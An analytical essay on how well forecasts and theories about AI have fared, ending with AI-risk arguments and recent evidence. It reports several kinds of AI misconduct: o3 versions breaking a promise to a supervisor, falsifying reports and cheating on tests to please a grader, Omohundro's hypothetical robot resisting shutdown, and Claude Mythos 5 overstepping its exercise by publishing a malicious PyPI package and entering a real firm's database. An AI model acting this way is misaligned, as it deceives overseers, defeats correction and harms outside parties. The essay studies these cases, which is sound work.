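In 1974 Hans Moravec, a robotics student at Stanford, compared the switching of neurons with the switching of circuits and estimated that a brain does about a trillion operations a second. For 20 years AI researchers had been limited to computers that did a million, so the figure seemed "horribly pessimistic", he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. But he had also noticed that the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970.

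Moravec later raised his estimate. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion. Matching the retina took about a billion instructions a second. The brain is 100,000 times larger, so he put the whole brain at 100 trillion. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) extended the trend in computing and predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s. The prediction was approximately right. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for about $1,600 does roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

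The date came from a trend in hardware, but predicting intelligence from hardware requires a theory. Moravec's theory was that most human cleverness is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of computation and stored knowledge. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, he said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious part. Robin Hanson asked whether, if so, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since roughly followed the first part of this suggestion, giving a small number of researchers very large amounts of computing power.

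Moravec was wrong about the route to machine intelligence. He expected robots to acquire the unconscious skills of perception and movement in stages, as brains did during evolution, and he treated these skills as a necessary foundation for reasoning. Language models contradicted this claim by learning to write essays and prove theorems while robots still struggled to clear a table. A computer with the processing power of a brain was not enough either, since developers train these models on thousands of chips. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gave a cautious date of 2050 for robots that begin to rival human intelligence.

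Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, relied on the same trend. His doctoral thesis defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but the definition did not include a date for human-level AI. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg assumed that computers doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022.

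At the end of 2011 Legg kept his predicted dates and added that he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do each of these things, but no single system did them all. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will handle the mental tasks most people typically do. His 2009 forecast is still unsettled, but few others from that year look as good.

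Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more theoretical case in a 2014 conference talk. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in a tenth of a second takes at most about ten steps in a row. A big network with ten layers should therefore be able to do it too, and Sutskever concluded that success was guaranteed with enough data. The argument depends on an artificial unit doing about as much as a neuron, and on training finding the right parameters. It was a good guide to image recognition and translation, but it did not cover tasks that take people longer than a tenth of a second, and language models turned out to need written steps for those.

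By 2020, OpenAI had measured a regular improvement in text prediction as models grew. That year, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen cited this trend in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* and added a theory that a network can make the last improvements in predicting text only by learning the facts and reasoning behind it. He was right that larger models would be far more capable, although their developers did not rely on size alone.

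These people are easy to find because they were right. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews makes the general case for them. As a journalist in 2015, he dismissed worries about advanced AI as speculation, but he now thinks reasoning from first principles worked "shockingly well in this case". He also mentions the Extropians as a counter-example, a group of technological optimists whose forecasts went badly wrong. Matthews works for a funder of AI safety research and names mostly forecasters who did well, so his essay has the same weakness as Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's errors. A fairer test needs a collection of forecasts that were not chosen by outcome.

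### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The largest early collection has 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of them dates for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues found almost no agreement among these dates. Even after they left out dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. Over a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the forecasts that had already failed looked much like the rest. Psychologists would expect this, because experts judge well when they make similar decisions often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that kind of practice.

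Armstrong and colleagues also reported that experts' dates were no different from other people's. This well-known finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Moravec, Good and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding had followed. Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them:

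| Forecaster | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups seem to differ. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that the researchers in the top row are better informed.

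The 95 dates are also not independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one such graph came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Moderate early opinions are also easy to overlook. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980, and added that the last 15 of those 20 years might be 10 or 500.

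The 1972 survey of computer scientists is better evidence of ordinary opinion than most forecasts in the collection, because its respondents were asked for their views, whereas most forecasters volunteered theirs. It apparently counts as only one of the 95 entries. Most respondents expected human-level AI within fifty years and were too optimistic, but events have not contradicted the rest. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey until 2005.

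Even a careful reader might have struggled to tell the good forecasts from the bad ones at the time. Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus's 1965 report with the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, where ten people were expected to make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. The proposal looked much more reliable. It was written by Shannon, McCarthy, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed an IBM computer. They divided the problem into parts, pointed to earlier successes and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Yet Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus, the outsider, had done far better.

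Their verdict dates from 2014 and now looks too favourable to Dreyfus, since digital machines turned out to be able to handle language. The proposal's timetable was far too optimistic, but its underlying conjecture, that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, has gained much support since. Its literal promise of an advance on "one or more" of the problems is also too vague to score. Even so, in 1965 the writers' credentials were a poor guide to which document would help a reader predict the next thirty years.

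### Forecasters without a theory

Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 mostly extended exponential trends in computing. Armstrong's nine volunteers rated 42 per cent of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues found impressive for such specific claims. Other volunteers, in a less careful exercise, rated them lower. Kurzweil scored himself much higher, at 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, and these self-assessments deserve less trust than the trends he used.

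Surveys of experts mostly collect judgements without a stated theory or calculation. In 2016 Grace asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found that the researchers had forecast six milestones too early and six too late. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and AI reached nine milestones sooner than that survey's median forecast and none later. The new respondents expected AI not to play championship poker until 2027, although it had done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked.

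The 2016 survey's good result was also partly luck of timing, because its forecasts for distant dates could not yet be checked. Respondents expected machines to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, about forty years too late. The wording of the questions also greatly affected the answers. The median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation.

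Forecasting tournaments score people on precise questions and often pay for accuracy. One of the worst misses concerned MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored about 7 per cent in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent for June 2022, and the result was 50.3 per cent. MATH's creators had observed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they expected that substantial progress would require better methods. It did, but those methods arrived within eighteen months. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the forecasting site Metaculus and his own forecasts had done well. Superforecasters, who have strong records on general questions, had underestimated progress, and he ranked them below AI experts.

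The largest comparison so far is a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals but still did not beat the trend rule. But many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities such as the cost of green hydrogen, so this is weak evidence that trend lines work well for AI.

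In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated scores on standard tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out overall, and the forecasts did only a little better than chance.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. A review by the research group Epoch AI covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some starting scores are ranges because OpenAI announced a much better model during the survey.

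| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
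| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five tests, though only slightly on two of them. The error on revenue was much larger, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But many people assumed revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

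The success rates of trend forecasts and theories can't be compared directly, because tournament forecasters predict numbers a few years ahead, such as test scores, while most theorists made claims about what machines could never do, such as translate, or would do decades later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks to humanity, so it is little help in deciding whose view of those risks to trust.

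### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

A fairer comparison would use probabilities that people with rival theories gave for the same event. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky, came close to this in November 2021. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

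In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won their bet. The OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) had predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30 per cent on MATH by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google's model had the same score as OpenAI's, 35 out of 42, and had solved the same five problems.

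The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave the result. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16 per cent chance and Christiano gave it 8 per cent, a ratio of 2:1. Someone who had equal confidence in them beforehand would therefore raise their confidence in Yudkowsky from 50 to 67 per cent. Someone who had trusted Christiano nine times as much would still favour him by 9:2. It would take seven independent wins of this size to move even odds past 100:1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1:1 in Christiano's favour, because both men expected that result.

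Christiano had said in advance that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. But he warned that the bet tested little more than his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

Chance played a part as well. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the contest had five easy or medium problems and one extremely hard one, which neither model solved. In 2024, a Google system had already solved a harder problem than any of those five. Christiano had expected something like this, saying that an AI with four attempts would probably get one easy year.

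Yudkowsky still thought a gold medal was unlikely, but he gave it a higher probability than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who put it at 2.3 per cent. In the comments under Christiano's post, one reader put it at 30 per cent, which beat Yudkowsky's forecast by nearly as much as his beat Christiano's. When asked why the figure was so high, the reader gave only an intuition that winning gold would be easier than most people thought.

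## Whether the failures count against today's theoretical arguments for AI risk

The Olympiad settled Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano in less than four years. No contest will settle whether advanced AI endangers humanity, so some sceptics judge that claim by how earlier theories about AI turned out. Their argument has two premises:

1. Theories of intelligence have been a poor guide to what machines would do.
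2. The main arguments that advanced AI is dangerous are theories of the same kind. They reason from an idealised model of an agent or of a training process, and for that reason one can call them abstract-model risk arguments.

The sceptics conclude that these arguments deserve little weight.

The premise about the record is mostly true. Simon, Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus all had careful reasons for forecasts that failed. But historians and critics have mostly collected famous cases, and nobody has counted how often ordinary theories did well. Moravec and Legg, who each combined a theory with a trend, have done better than most. Forecasters without a theory also made large errors, for example about the MATH problems. The record shows that a convincing theory of intelligence can easily be wrong about machines, but it doesn't show that theories do worse than guesses.

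The premise that arguments for AI risk are the same kind of thing as the failed predictions depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares a new case. The arguments could be grouped with theories of intelligence, warnings about new technologies, or engineers' analyses of how a machine might fail, each with a different record. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction from AI has no useful reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

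They direct this point at people who quote a probability of doom, but it applies equally to a sceptic who wants to derive a low probability from the failures of Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus. One can still fairly use the old cases as a list of faults to look for in today's arguments.

### How far an argument should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, then reads an argument for it and can find no mistake. How much the argument should raise their estimate depends on how often false claims also have arguments that look sound. Imagine 100 such claims, 10 true and 90 false.

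- If 80 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones have a sound-looking argument, that makes 8 true claims and 36 false ones. The argument is twice as likely to look sound if the claim is true, and the reader should now give the claim 8 chances in 44, or 18 per cent.
- If the figures are 90 per cent and 10 per cent, there are 9 true claims and 9 false ones. The argument is nine times as likely to look sound if the claim is true, and the reader should go to 50 per cent.

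The past failures are evidence about that ratio. Able people found nothing wrong with Bar-Hillel's demonstration or with the statisticians' case against large networks, yet the conclusions were false. This suggests that arguments about AI often look sound even when their conclusions are false, so a ratio of two is easier to defend than a ratio of nine.

A reader might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent before hearing an argument for it. If the argument would look equally sound whether or not its conclusion were true, it gives the reader no reason to change that estimate. Past failures can therefore justify giving an argument little weight without showing that its conclusion is improbable. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be alarming even without the argument.

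The example's weak point is its starting figure. A reader who began at 1 per cent would reach only about 8 per cent after the stronger argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody has a good basis for choosing a starting figure. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but forecasters of AI risk have no comparable data or theory. After AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

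A good track record doesn't help to choose between them either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score better. In practice, a track record would not expose someone who turned every one-in-a-million risk into a 1 per cent risk. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess that the risk is small.

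### What the failures were about

A defender of the risk arguments can object that many of the failed predictions were claims that machines could not do something. If a bad record counts against alarming theories, it must also count against reassuring ones.

Reassuring theories about AI risk can have some of the same faults as the failed predictions. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) doubt that AIs will scheme, meaning pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can pursue others later. One reason they give briefly is that scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard for modern networks because these behave like collections of shallower ones. This argument ignores a model's ability to write out its reasoning, as do forecasts based on what a transformer can do in a single pass.

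However, this objection supports only the part of a risk argument that assumes AI will be powerful. Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel and the others underestimated what machines would be able to do, but their mistakes are not evidence about what a powerful AI would aim at. A sceptic can accept that machines will do everything people can and still doubt that they will turn against anyone.

A theory can also predict the right outcome but be wrong about how it will come about. Simon correctly predicted that a computer would become chess champion, but he was wrong about the method. Perhaps Yudkowsky was likewise right about the danger of AI, even if he was wrong that a small project in a basement would build it. The method didn't matter in chess because the rules define winning the same way for every program. But arguments for AI risk often include a premise about how AI will develop. Garfinkel points out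 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that the classic presentations usually began by arguing for a very sudden jump in AI's abilities and based the rest of their case on it. He allows that strong arguments without this premise may exist. Someone still has to make those arguments, and they may support a lower estimate of the risk.

Defenders also say that a person's record has no bearing on whether their argument is valid. This is true of a complete argument: Gödel's theorem would still be true if a habitual liar had proved it. But Armstrong and colleagues observe that experts' predictions about AI are often logically incomplete, and that the expert's judgement has to fill the gaps. A poor record is a reason to distrust that judgement. A reader with enough time should identify and check those judgements directly, after which the author's record hardly matters.

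### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one of the most influential of these arguments in 2008. In a ten-minute talk that year, which he published as a transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asked how a robot that only wanted to play chess could harm anyone. His answer goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It doesn't matter what the goal is or how people built the system.
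2. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. It will therefore want to improve itself, and will take care not to change its goal by accident.
3. It will try to become consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles for ever and gain nothing. A theorem from economics states that an agent avoids this kind of waste only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and maximised the average score it could expect.
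4. It will protect its goal, because a robot that came to want something else would stop working towards chess.
5. It will resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
6. It will gather energy, matter, space and time, which help with almost any goal, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced it to the step about being switched off and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could easily explain it to friends. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for careful design. In the talk, he was less hopeful about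 one drive, calling it "a hopeless task" to stop such systems from improving themselves.

A real chess program does none of this. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. That is true of Deep Blue, which had no way to represent a power cable, but not of a language model that can run commands on a computer and read a message about its own shutdown. Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to systems that can reason about the world outside their task, and such systems now exist.

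Even people who agreed with him thought the argument was unfinished. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called it "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalize it mathematically. A theorem can prove that a certain kind of agent will seek resources, but not that training produces that kind of agent, just as the theorems in *Perceptrons* couldn't settle what multilayer networks would do.

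Armstrong and colleagues judge that Omohundro's predictions work much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They consider it nearly certain that an AI *could* develop these drives, since each would help it towards its goal. The claim that most advanced AIs *would* develop them needs more support. People are intelligent and have goals, yet many of them turn down power and money. People are also inconsistent but rarely lose much by it, so an AI might face little pressure to become perfectly consistent. One can reply that a person who turns down a promotion may value time with their family more, but any behaviour can be explained this way, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Driving in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago maximises one that rewards driving in circles. The economists' theorem alone therefore does not rule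 out any behaviour, and a forecast based on it also needs an assumption about which goals real systems will have.

Armstrong and colleagues still find the argument useful as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves. A designer can ask exactly where a real system departs from it. A forecast of danger requires that trained systems pursue stable goals, that those goals differ from the ones their developers intended, and that the systems can act on them, so these are the obvious assumptions to check.

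### Goals or habits

To assume stable goals is to assume that a trained network pursues one goal perfectly. This resembles the assumption that made Penrose's argument fail, which was that real computers reason perfectly.

Belrose and Pope dispute the assumption directly. They expect a network to learn a large number of habits that different situations trigger, because training favours specialising in the training tasks over the flexibility to pursue any goal. A "goal" is then a summary that people use to describe the resulting behaviour. They think many people instead picture an AI as an engine for achieving goals, with the goal stored separately, so that the engine would serve a new goal equally well.

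They give the example of a hospital planning system whose explicit objective is to avoid lawsuits. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each is to lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given more and more plans to choose from, the system will probably find some that fool the second network, such as one in which the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. It won't start to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling operations.

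The example shows that finding an objective inside a system does not reveal what the system will do. It is weaker as a reply to Omohundro, whose argument does not require the goal to be a separate component. A system that keeps finding new ways around obstacles to the same result is dangerous to obstruct, even if its "goal" is only a description of its behavior. Whether real systems behave this way in situations their training did not cover has to be tested by experiment.

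### Counting the ways to go wrong

One popular argument that the goals will be wrong is based on counting. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith considered it in a report on scheming. The argument is that a model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training honestly, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal and do equally well by pretending, so there are "more" schemers and training will probably produce one.

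Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits each. One experiment trained a network to add using 992 of these pairs, and in principle it could have answered the rest in any way at all. Nearly all of those ways are wrong, so by counting one would expect it to fail on new sums, but networks trained on this problem learn to add. Ordinary training avoids the bad solutions even though they exist. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and found that their parameters were often close to those of good networks.

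Like the capacity bound, the no-free-lunch theorem and Yudkowsky's count of possible categories of smiles, the counting argument relies on a count of possibilities, which does not show which of them training will produce. Belrose and Pope are right about this, and the argument should carry very little weight.

They go further and conclude that there is very little reason left to worry about scheming. That doesn't follow, because refuting an argument only returns readers to what they believed before they heard it. The parody also differs from scheming because a successful schemer would pass the kind of test that exposes memorisation. A network that memorises its examples fails as soon as someone tests it on new ones, so developers noticed the problem and spent decades choosing methods that avoid it.

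Training can also produce an unintended goal for reasons unrelated to counting. In one experiment, a program was trained on a video game in which a coin lay at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. Its designers couldn't have noticed this during training, because both goals led to the same behaviour.

### A model that follows its grader

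Similarly, a language model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to do what users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) to reward. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, looked for a way to tell the two apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this is difficult because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

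They therefore changed the model's information about its grader by generating thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, and training two copies of the model on different sets. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaved, so the model could not simply imitate what it had read.

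Both copies then did a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but could finish only by using it. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, both from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
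|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. Reading that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty made little difference, but reading that the grader demanded it almost stopped the model from lying. The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports.

The researchers' main measurements used harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The questions set the grader's preference against the preferences of users, against those of OpenAI's leaders and against an invented European law. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to these rivals rose during training, while the rivals' influence relative to one another hardly changed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and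 the model had learned to cheat on them. This model was also much more sensitive to the grader than the model it was made from. In one such question, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained in the same way showed a much smaller rise, from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues list serious limits. The rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and less certain. Training on false documents may change a model in unintended ways. When they tested the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but it did badly with the model trained to please users. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how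 the released model behaves.

Even so, this is much better evidence for unintended goals than a count of possible minds. It identifies a particular wrong target and a reason for training to favour it, namely that following the grader works in almost every training task. Belrose and Pope expect an AI's goals to follow from the behaviour its training data illustrates. Here the rewarded behaviour was compatible with two targets, and the model moved towards the unintended one.

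The experiment gives less support to the assumption of stable goals. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another, and their method cannot show whether it pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Unlike Omohundro's robot, a model that follows its grader would presumably let people switch it off if it expected the grader to approve. The danger comes when the grader is absent, mistaken or open to manipulation.

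### A hacking exercise on the real internet

The best evidence about what such systems can do outside a laboratory came by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers. It later found a fourth, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in security exercises that required the model to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The tests also ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its released products.

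In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It decided to publish a malicious program there under that name. It needed an email address to register, and most email services required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside machines, apparently security firms' scanners, installed the program. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

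Omohundro's argument describes this part of the incident well. The model sought an email address, money and other people's passwords because they would help with its task, though nobody had told it to acquire them. It also had the skill to get some of them. Past sceptics usually underestimated machines, and anyone who still doubts that AI systems can act effectively in the world risks the same mistake. But PyPI removed the program within an hour, and breaking into one database falls far short of overpowering a government.

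The other evidence from these incidents fits the argument less well. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, concealed what they did or worked with other copies of themselves. It found that they had pursued an assigned goal recklessly, which is closer to overzealous obedience than to scheming. In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, although it continued in most reruns.

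Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, after editing what it had just read. When the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but hardly changed its actions. Only a direct statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the program by its original route in every rerun. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped it in 90 per cent of reruns when the model had just read it, but in only 40 per cent when the model had read it three steps earlier.

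These figures are hard to reconcile with a stable goal of either kind. A model whose goal was to win by any means would not have stopped when reminded, and one whose goal was to stay within the rules would not have forgotten them three steps later. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it is already doing and interprets new evidence to fit. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence alone, they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

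The assessment has weaknesses. Anthropic judged its own models and relied on other AI models to classify much of the material. In July it reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it withdrew this claim two months later because it had relied too much on what the models wrote. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. The assessment also leaves out an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in that incident after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

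In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. This suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour once they know about it. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Nobody knows whether they would do the same on the real internet.

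### Yudkowsky, Soares and the single attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim than this evidence supports. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training with anything like current methods will give AIs preferences that nobody can predict and that are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate well but produced people who like ice cream. They argue that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

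Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution could act only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will usually come to believe that lending money at interest is immoral if everyone around them believes it. Evolution and training do differ in this way, but both sides are reasoning from living creatures to machines, as Good did from lizards and Bender and Koller did from children. Neither analogy is strong evidence without experiments on networks. Barnett and his co-authors also have an interest in the outcome, since their company, Mechanize, works on AI and they open by saying that critics expect its work to destroy the world.

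Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no test could refute the book's theory. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by current models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as support for the idea that AIs have alien drives. Yet the book gives little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits plans to poison the office. They add that blackmail and antisemitism are human faults, not alien ones.

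The point about human faults is not very reassuring, because a person with unlimited power could be dangerous too. The complaint about testing is partly right. If blackmail by a model raises the probability of the theory, long experience without blackmail has to lower it, at least a little. But Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to discount friendly behavior, because the late version of o3 would have looked honest to anyone who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty.

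The book's case also depends on there being only one attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. They note that Microsoft can resist a good deal of outside control but cannot take over the world, and argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage, in which people can find and correct faults. Language models have become much easier to control since the first GPT.

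This works for faults that people can see, but Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. The company found the incidents by searching old transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against bad behaviour may teach a reward-seeking model only what its graders want in that setting. Their method makes this part of the dispute testable. The pessimists' forecast should lose support if developers train against reward-seeking and the measured effect disappears even in situations unlike the training, and gain support if models learn to behave well only where they expect a grader to check.
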